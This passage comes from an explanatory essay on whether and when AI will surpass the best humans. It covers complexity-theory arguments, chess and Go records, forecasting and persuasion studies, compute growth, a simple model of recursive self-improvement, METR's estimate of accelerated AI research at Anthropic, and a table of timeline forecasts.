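5. This would solve the known problem quickly, which is impossible if it is intractable. So Dr. Ingenia has no fast method.

"Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the situations. Refuting the exponential conjecture about 3-SAT doesn't affect the proof, because the new algorithms aren't fast in this sense.

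van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI produced in the near future will be a "decoy", which seems human-like until someone tests it rigorously. They add that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because putting the pieces together would be intractable as well.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap at step 2. A method could learn human behaviour without working on the examples in the known problem, because those examples can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, while human behaviour has far more structure. Chess players mostly make legal moves, for instance, and writers mostly produce grammatical sentences. The proof shows that no fast method can learn all the patterns in the known problem, but it doesn't show that no fast method can learn human behaviour.

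Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out things AI can already do. The mathematics doesn't change if you replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images, yet AI learned to label those photographs in 2012. The reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. AI succeeded at ImageNet partly because its designers used a kind of network that suits natural images. Children have a similar advantage, since their brains evolved to learn human behaviour, and they learn it within a couple of decades.

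One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour includes patterns that are impossible to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is too small. They could do more with pen and paper, but then the written steps might be part of the data and make the pattern easier to learn. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and the theorem doesn't settle that question, which depends on facts about people and the world.

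Van Rooij and colleagues expected AI models to make different kinds of mistakes from people, and in 2026 the models did so on *Humanity's First Exam*. The researchers also said that the errors couldn't be kept small, but the leading models slightly outscored people on that test. A few hundred questions cover only a tiny part of human life, so this doesn't show that AI can reproduce all of human behaviour, but it does make it hard to maintain that AI can't do better than chance.

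van Rooij and Guest haven't changed their minds. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, they warn that AI models will never be an adequate substitute for understanding human thought. They may be right about that, but Altman and Amodei don't claim that AI thinks as people do. A chess program wins without playing like a person, and no human mathematician would have written the Riemann proof in the form it has.

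## How much room is there above the best people?

Physics allows far more computation than a brain performs, but this matters only if extra computation gives better results at things people want done. No machine will beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because the game ends in a draw if both players avoid mistakes. If most important work were like that, AI could equal the best people without getting noticeably ahead of them.

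### The narrow band

Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay that people wrongly picture intelligence on a scale that runs from a "village idiot" to Einstein. He thought the two men would be almost at the same point on a scale that also included mice and chimpanzees. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Both expect AI to spend a long time below the human range, cross it quickly and keep going.

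Any two healthy people have the same brain parts, made of the same kinds of cells. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a person's and otherwise fairly similar, yet people build spacecraft and chimpanzees don't. If that modest difference in brains had such large effects, another step up of the same size might too.

Evolution couldn't easily make brains much bigger, because food and the width of the birth canal limit their size, but engineers can fill a warehouse with computer chips and give it as much power as a town uses. Brain cells also fire at most a few hundred times per second, while a chip goes through billions of cycles per second.

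Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They say nobody has a well-defined scale for comparing the intelligence of species, let alone a one-dimensional one. They also point out that people today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, who built no spacecraft either, and that most of the difference in ability comes from knowledge and tools.

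This weakens the chimpanzee comparison but doesn't refute it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn physics, so something about the human brain is necessary for that. But one large jump in ability between species is poor evidence that the next increase in brainpower would bring another.

### What digital systems can do that brains can't

A better reason to expect room above people is that computers differ from brains in specific ways. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow as computing power grows. Bostrom's book separates minds that are faster, minds made of many parts working together, and minds that are better in quality. The six advantages contribute to these in different ways:

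| Advantage | What it means | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | An AI model can take in several books in seconds | Faster |
| Processing speed | More computing power lets it think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once | Faster, and smarter where longer thought gives better answers |
| Memory | It can hold far more in mind at once, and memorise large parts of the internet | Smarter |
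| Moving between computers | It can switch to better hardware, perhaps even while running | None directly, but it makes upgrades easy |
| Exact copying | Anyone with the files can duplicate it, including everything it has learned | More numerous |
| Shared experience | Copies can pool what each of them learns | Smarter, if there are many copies |

Memory is the clearest example of an advantage that makes a single mind smarter. Suppose a rare side effect of a drug shows up only when someone compares 40 case reports from different countries. A doctor who can keep only a handful of cases in mind may never notice the pattern, even after reading all 40. A better memory would help the doctor more than extra time.

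A faster mind can produce better work when time is limited, as it is for most real tasks. A copy of an engineer's mind that ran ten times as fast would finish a year's work in about five weeks and make the same mistakes. But given the same deadline as the engineer, it could try ten designs instead of one, so its final design would often be better. Chess programs also reliably play better with more time per move.

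Copying improves quality only if the copies make different mistakes. If 101 advisers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still right only 60% of the time.

Sharing experience has limits too. Identical copies of an AI can exchange the adjustments that training makes to their internal numbers, so each could in principle learn from what all of them did, while people have to put what they've learned into words first. But Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions may not teach an AI what those decisions cause. For instance, if a doctor gives a strong drug only to the sickest patients, recordings of the treatment could make the drug look deadly.

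More bandwidth isn't always better, either. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people think in compact, general ideas partly because they can communicate so little per second. A machine that can transmit everything has less need to summarise, and may never learn to form such ideas. Training on human writing seems to give AI models some of them anyway, but Genewein and colleagues aren't sure that this is enough.

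### How long machines took to cross the human range

If the range of human ability is narrow, AI should cross it quickly. AI Impacts (2020) tested this by finding when machines reached different human levels at several tasks.

| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than everyone | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner | Better than everyone | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner | Better than everyone | Over 30 years |
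| StarCraft, a video game of strategy | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Spotting eye damage from diabetes | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 years |
| Sorting ImageNet photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

These crossings were mostly slow. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that Go programs took at most 19 years to get from the first attempt to beginner level, and then more than 30 to surpass the best players. If the human range were only a tiny part of the scale, we would expect the second stage to have been shorter than the first.

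The image recognition results fit the narrow-band view better. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes a test in which a person or program makes five guesses at what a picture shows and scores a point if any of them is right. Machines took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, and only three more to reach that of a trained one. But trained and untrained people may not differ much at this task.

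AI took a decade to go from "just below expert" to "expert" at detecting eye damage from diabetes. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* explains that researchers usually mark each reading against the pooled opinion of several experts. This leaves room to score above an individual expert, because the panel corrects some of that expert's mistakes.

Defenders of the narrow band can reply that the number of years a program took to improve doesn't measure how far it improved. A few enthusiasts with slow computers wrote the early Go programs, and progress became much faster once large companies got involved. General-purpose AI models have also improved faster than the old game programs. They passed the average person on technical questions in late 2022, and by 2026 one was helping to prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove.

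How much people differ from one another also doesn't determine how much room there is above the best of them. They could differ enormously and all still be far from the best possible performance.

### Past the champions

Chess seems to be like this. Players have Elo ratings, and the rating difference d between two players predicts the stronger one's share of the points:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

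A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% in their games. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882, and a beginner at a club might be rated 1000. Stockfish, a free chess program, is rated about 3650 on lists that rank programs. If those ratings were comparable with human ones, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against it, perhaps from two draws and 98 losses.

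Human and program chess ratings are only roughly comparable, because programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another. If the comparison holds, the human range is wide, at about 1,900 points from beginner to Carlsen, but the best programs are nearly 800 points above him, too far for him to have a realistic chance against them.

Chess programs may now have little room left to improve, though. From the normal starting position, the best ones draw most of their games against one another, so organisers make them start from positions that favour one side to get fewer draws. Most experts think perfect play leads to a draw.

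In Go, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016. The next year, its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned without studying human games, beat the version that had played Lee 100–0. AI Impacts counts 2017 as the year machines passed people, and says they kept improving for three more years. People had played Go for more than two thousand years, many of them professionally, without coming close to the limit of how well it can be played.

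A program that is far stronger than people overall can still be weaker in some positions. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program. Researchers had trained a second program to search for the first one's weaknesses, and Pelrine learned the trick it found, which was to surround a group of stones in a way that the Go program failed to detect but almost any human player would have seen as a danger.

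### Tasks with a ceiling

Draughts is more complex than noughts and crosses but simpler than chess. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved by computer that perfect play leads to a draw. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, had lost fewer than ten games in over forty years. Machines eventually became better than everyone, but they had very little room to improve on Tinsley.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of what matters in the real world is more like draughts than chess, with little room above the best people. They accept that machines far outplay people at chess, but say this is because chess rewards fast calculation. They add that most work doesn't, and that where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build simple automatic tools for the fast parts. In other work they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning error that no person or machine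 can avoid because the world is partly random.

In an interview with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Narayanan used writing as an example. He said it isn't clear what it would mean to write much better than a good professional, and that he doesn't believe in a magic piece of text that could persuade you of something you never wanted to believe.

On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They added that it's hard to say how much to allow for minor human failings, such as overconfidence in forecasters or impatience in persuaders. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, treats the predictions as already false or soon to be.

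A standard way of scoring forecasts makes the idea of irreducible error precise. Give an event that happens the value 1 and one that doesn't the value 0, and square the difference between this value and the forecast. If the event's real chance is q and the forecast is p, the average error is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

A forecaster's average squared error comes partly from the uncertainty of the event itself and partly from how far the forecast is from the true probability. Only the second part depends on the forecaster. If an event has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, has an average squared error of 0.21, and one who says 60% has 0.22. Being ten points off adds only 0.01, so a superintelligence could beat a good human forecaster only narrowly.

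But the "real chance" depends on what one can find out. Suppose half of the events that look 70% likely to everybody have a 90% chance, and the other half a 50% chance, given facts that nobody has found yet. Someone who finds those facts has an average error of 0.17, so 0.21 was the floor only for people with the usual information.

### Forecasting contests

The best human forecasters are the superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in a large research programme led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* said that AI had caught up with them. Its author, Scott Alexander, had met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Stories like this are weak evidence, because founders whose AIs lost money have less reason to talk about it.

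The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gave better evidence the same month. On ForecastBench, AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from public forecasting platforms. The best system, from Cassi AI, trailed the superforecasters, but the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would put Cassi's system at least that far behind about 41% of the time. On questions from the platforms, it ranked slightly ahead of the superforecasters' median forecast.

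Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also counted as indistinguishable, with p-values of about 0.15. Those results are compatible with equality, but also with people still having a small lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, though experiments have found that teams do better. The Institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

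Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the betting prices they see. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined whether anyone on ForecastBench does better than copying the price. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough finished questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

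This is the best evidence for a ceiling in forecasting, because it's what we would expect if prices already reflected nearly everything knowable. It isn't conclusive, because after correcting for 527 tests, a forecaster needs a large lead to count as better, and the formula above shows why large leads are rare.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests with a fresh human baseline. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method used in early 2026. Ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answered 99 questions. They had three days for each one and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus compared their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. On a question whose answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

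100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability),

so zero is a tie and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score in each contest:

| Contest | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
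| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that where the Pros gave a 50% chance to what happened, the bots gave it roughly 41%. At −0.26, the bots gave it 49.9%. In both 2026 contests, Metaculus's Pros no longer had the "large margin" that Good Judgment had cited. Their remaining lead is too small to distinguish from luck.

As individuals, people still did a little better. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best.

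Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because no contest shows AI meaningfully beating a trained team. But improving machines have to match people before they can pass them, so we would expect a tie at this point even if there were no ceiling. It would be much stronger evidence of a ceiling if bots stayed level with the Pros for several more years while AI improved at everything else.

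de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives a reason to expect them to go further. He forecasts himself, and works with a company that makes AI forecasters. He thinks human judgment matters less than he used to, because people often rely on it only when proper research would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. His company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. This is a way of finding facts that nobody else has dug up, so speed may matter more in forecasting than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. He also lists faults that look fixable, such as web pages that the AI can't open.

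### Persuasion experiments

Until recently, experiments also suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a tiny difference that could easily be chance. Results varied a lot with the model, the subject and whether people had a conversation or read a single message.

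*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), a much larger test from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In its first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to professional canvassers and elite debaters. The researchers gave the best of them time to prepare and large cash rewards for success.

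In an experiment about giving to charity, AI brought in nearly three times the donations that expert human persuaders did. But when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, coached debaters could match it.

That result weakens the ceiling argument but also supports part of it. If experts had been near the limit of what a text conversation can achieve, nothing could have tripled the donations they raised. But the AI seems to have won largely by packing more material into the same conversation, so the experts may be close to the limit for a given number of words. Narayanan and Kapoor said that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and persuasion by text appears to be an exception.

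Their prediction was narrower and concerned persuading people to act against their own interests. A donation costs the giver something, but as they pointed out about an earlier experiment, people often give to charity without any persuasion. Nobody has shown that an AI can talk people into ruining themselves more often than a skilled con artist can, and testing this ethically would be hard.

Success in an experiment may not carry over to ordinary life either. Altman predicted in 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026) quotes him in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and accepts that AI is superhumanly persuasive in the studies, but argues that it doesn't have the same effect outside them, where AIs "can't make you listen".

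Participants in an experiment have agreed to have the conversation, but people outside one may not listen. Suppose that 40% of people listen to a canvasser because there's a human on the doorstep, and the canvasser persuades 5% of those listeners. That is 2 of every 100 people approached. An AI that persuades 15% of its listeners but gets only 5% of people to listen persuades fewer than 1 in 100, although it's three times as persuasive once a conversation starts.

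Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion using a broader definition of persuasion that includes building relationships, capturing attention and deceiving people. Linch separates the median professional from the peak of human ability, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person, which the experiments did not test. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise doubts that AI's skill in conversation will easily become real influence.

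These are good reasons to doubt that AI already outdoes the best human persuaders in the world at large, but they aren't evidence of a ceiling on persuasion. A human campaigner can become much more influential by gaining trust or a larger audience, and perhaps an AI could too.

### Could a machine understand something that people can't?

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks there is no higher kind of understanding for machines to reach. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers". His argument goes roughly like this:

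1. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another one can, given enough time and memory.
2. Thinking is a kind of computation, so whatever a superintelligent machine does when it understands something is a computation too.
3. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.
4. A mind that can create new explanations at all can, in principle, create any explanation. There is no partly universal kind of mind with a better kind above it.
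5. Machines can therefore surpass people in speed and memory, but nothing that they understand is closed to people in principle.

Step 3 is true but doesn't prove much, because a clerk could follow by hand every calculation an AI model makes while translating Hungarian and never learn a word of Hungarian. The argument therefore depends on step 4, which nobody has proved. One point in its favour is that people worked out quantum physics with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, which would be surprising if human understanding stopped not far beyond what hunting and gathering required. But if there were things we couldn't understand, we might well not know about them.

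Even if step 4 is right, people might still read too slowly and remember too little to follow an explanation. Reading the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude would take about 16 years at ten seconds per line, eight hours a day, every day of the year. A proof ten times as long would take about 160 years. Someone who spent their life reading it would also have to remember in old age what they had read in their twenties.

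Deutsch could reply that a good explanation is short. Newton's laws take a few lines and save us from memorising where every planet has been, and Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the Riemann proof enormously too. But a short version may not exist. Whatever length you choose, logicians can write down a brief statement whose shortest proof from a given set of axioms is longer. Stronger axioms allow shorter proofs of some of these statements, but other brief statements still have unmanageably long proofs from the stronger axioms.

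People can also divide up an explanation that is too long for any one of them. Probably no single person understands every part of an airliner, but the engineers who build it together understand all of it. If explanations can be divided this way, humanity might eventually understand whatever a machine does, even if it took many generations.

That would still leave the individual far behind. A machine that thought like a person but a thousand times as fast would do 80 years of thinking in about a month. Even if Deutsch is right that a child born today can in principle understand anything, the child could die before getting through what the machine worked out in that month.

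## When do forecasters expect machines to pass people at almost everything?

Most forecasts start from trends that have held for about a decade: chips get cheaper, companies buy more of them, and researchers find ways to get more out of each one. Forecasters then judge how much the extra computing power will improve AI, and whether AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. Forecasts published within three weeks of each other in November 2026 ranged from 2027 to 2040, partly because forecasters disagree about that speedup and partly because they are predicting different events.

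### How fast computing power is growing

Genewein and colleagues break the growth into three parts:

- Hardware: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year.
- Spending: companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it each year.
- Algorithms: better methods make each unit of computing power go about 3 times as far each year.

Researchers use the term effective compute for computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Each year it grows 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms. Together these multiply to 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10 to be cautious. At that rate, effective compute would grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade and ten billionfold in ten years. For every copy of an AI model that can run today, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people alive.

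Each of the three factors is uncertain, and the errors compound. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would make the total 22.5 times a year. After four years, the results under the two estimates would differ by a factor of 16.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some evidence for the higher figure on 4 December 2026, when he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Kaplan says outsiders had typically guessed too high. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they account for a bit less than half of the yearly doublings in effective compute. If they improve sixfold,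 they account for 58%, which fits "dominated" better.

This matters for forecasts because a company can improve its algorithms without waiting for new chip factories. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. If spending on chips slowed, algorithmic progress would probably slow too.

### Why ten times the compute is not ten times the ability

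A company can use extra effective compute to run more copies of a model, let each copy think for longer, or train a better model. Running more copies can get more work done, but it doesn't make any of them smarter.

Even for training, nobody knows how much ability rises with effective compute. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, ability rises by one step a year, which is steady progress but no explosion. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it rises tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between. The question may not have a definite answer if Lewis is right that AI capability has no scale on which equal steps mean equal gains.

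Forecasters therefore use substitutes, such as pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In November 2026, OpenAI published its figures for 13 models, tested on code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Nobody can convert this change into a date by which AI will draft contracts better than most lawyers.

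### A simple model of recursive self-improvement

To see when recursive self-improvement would accelerate progress, suppose AI does all the research on algorithms and the company never buys another chip. Every time the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

The next improvement will usually be harder to find, though. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. To double efficiency once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do that work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

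2^(1/r) / 2.

This is less than 1 when r is greater than 1. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |

In the top row, the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. That can't happen, and Genewein and colleagues expect limits to bend the curve into an S shape long before then, but nobody knows at what level it would flatten out. In the bottom row, progress still slows even though AI does all the research. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires r to be above 1.

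The model leaves out experiments. If thinking and experiments matter equally, a standard economic formula implies that doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips makes research only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2. But better algorithms can also reduce the computing power experiments need, which would lower the threshold back towards 1.

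Past progress is also an imperfect guide to r, because some new methods bring large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. A company whose stock of chips had stopped growing could not expect such gains to continue, so an estimate based on its past progress would be too high. Davidson thinks the distortion is small, because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, before their computing power has changed much. He wants the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

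### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

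OpenAI's November follow-up estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long.

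The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These are the company's own estimates, and the mix of tasks may have changed as well as the agents. If researchers handed over harder work as they came to trust the agents more, the true improvement is larger than the measured one.

Choosing what to try next is a different skill from carrying out a task. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured part of that skill with eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, did the programming. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, at least two on each, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the baseline score with about 43% of the computing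 power, making it 2.3 times as efficient. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead may be slight.

This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but the models' final scores show no such acceleration. Both can be true if scores rise slowly towards the end of a run. When doubling the computing power adds only three points, a model that scores three points higher looks twice as efficient. Forecasters who use the efficiency trend will therefore get much earlier dates than those who use the trend in final scores.

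TasteVal also gives the model its research problem, and AI seems weaker at judging which problems deserve attention. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers mostly agreed. Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing.

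### Anthropic's doubled pace

None of these results shows how much faster AI as a whole is improving. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data that included scores for unreleased models.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80%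 of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

There are several reasons for caution. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR found that AI can't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life". But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

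Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. Progress comes partly from growing training compute, which hasn't sped up. To double the total, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
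2. Better algorithms require experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or roughly four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But squaring magnifies any error in METR's estimate. With the growth figures from Genewein and colleagues, the first two steps give a 10-fold speed-up in labour if overall progress is twice as fast, but only a 3.5-fold speed-up if it is 1.4 times as fast.

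The doubling may also have a less dramatic explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced "reasoning" models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody attributed that speed-up to AI researchers. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic just got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the 2024 part of this account, since it dates a 90% acceleration in the best models to April of that year.

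METR partly agrees. It thinks other factors probably helped start Anthropic's acceleration, but it disagrees about what keeps the pace high now, and Anthropic has redacted METR's reasons. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, suggests that something else has changed in 2026. But OpenAI is a different company, and larger training runs or better data could also explain the fall. So there is good evidence that AI research has sped up, and weaker evidence that AI is the main cause.

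### What could slow it down

Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that AI companies may run out of high-quality human text to train on later this decade. Models can produce more text themselves, but training on it can make them worse. They can also practise on problems that a computer can mark, which mathematics and programming supply endlessly. Tasks such as judging whether a witness is lying have no such supply, so if human data runs short, AI could get further ahead where it already leads but improve little at other tasks.

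Experiments could be a tighter limit than the square-root rule implies, because that rule assumes that more thought can always make up for fewer experiments. If test runs take four weeks of a ten-week project, AI can't get the total below four weeks by thinking faster, just as it can't shorten the wait in a drug trial. Researchers can get around this limit only by finding ways to learn as much from shorter or fewer runs, which is what TasteVal measures.

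Spending can't grow 2.5 times a year for long either. An industry that spent $500 billion this year would have to spend $49 trillion five years from now, well above the yearly output of the United States. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times a year, provided algorithms kept improving at the same rate with less new hardware for experiments.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally that the assumption that growth will keep accelerating for a long time is very strong and needs equally strong evidence. He doubts it because good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, physical resources run out, and in fields such as chess, exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains.

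Ideas do get harder to find, but this is a weaker objection than it looks, because r can still stay above 1. By one well-known estimate, keeping chips improving at their usual rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. In the simple model above, that gives an r of about 5, far more than acceleration requires. But chip research also had ever larger factories and budgets, so r for AI algorithms may be much lower.

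Thorstad's other points are better reasons to think that acceleration would end than that it won't begin. If it ended after five doublings, algorithms would still be 32 times as efficient as at the start, on top of what companies gained from buying more chips. That may be enough to make Amodei's claim true, even if nothing like a singularity happens.

### The forecasts

| Forecaster and date of forecast | Event | When |
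|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | "Superhuman AI" | About 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
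| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About a 20% chance before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (even odds) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 (even odds) |

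The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the first event in the table in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research skill gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that researchers report gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, gives February 2027. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although the group wants companies to do so.

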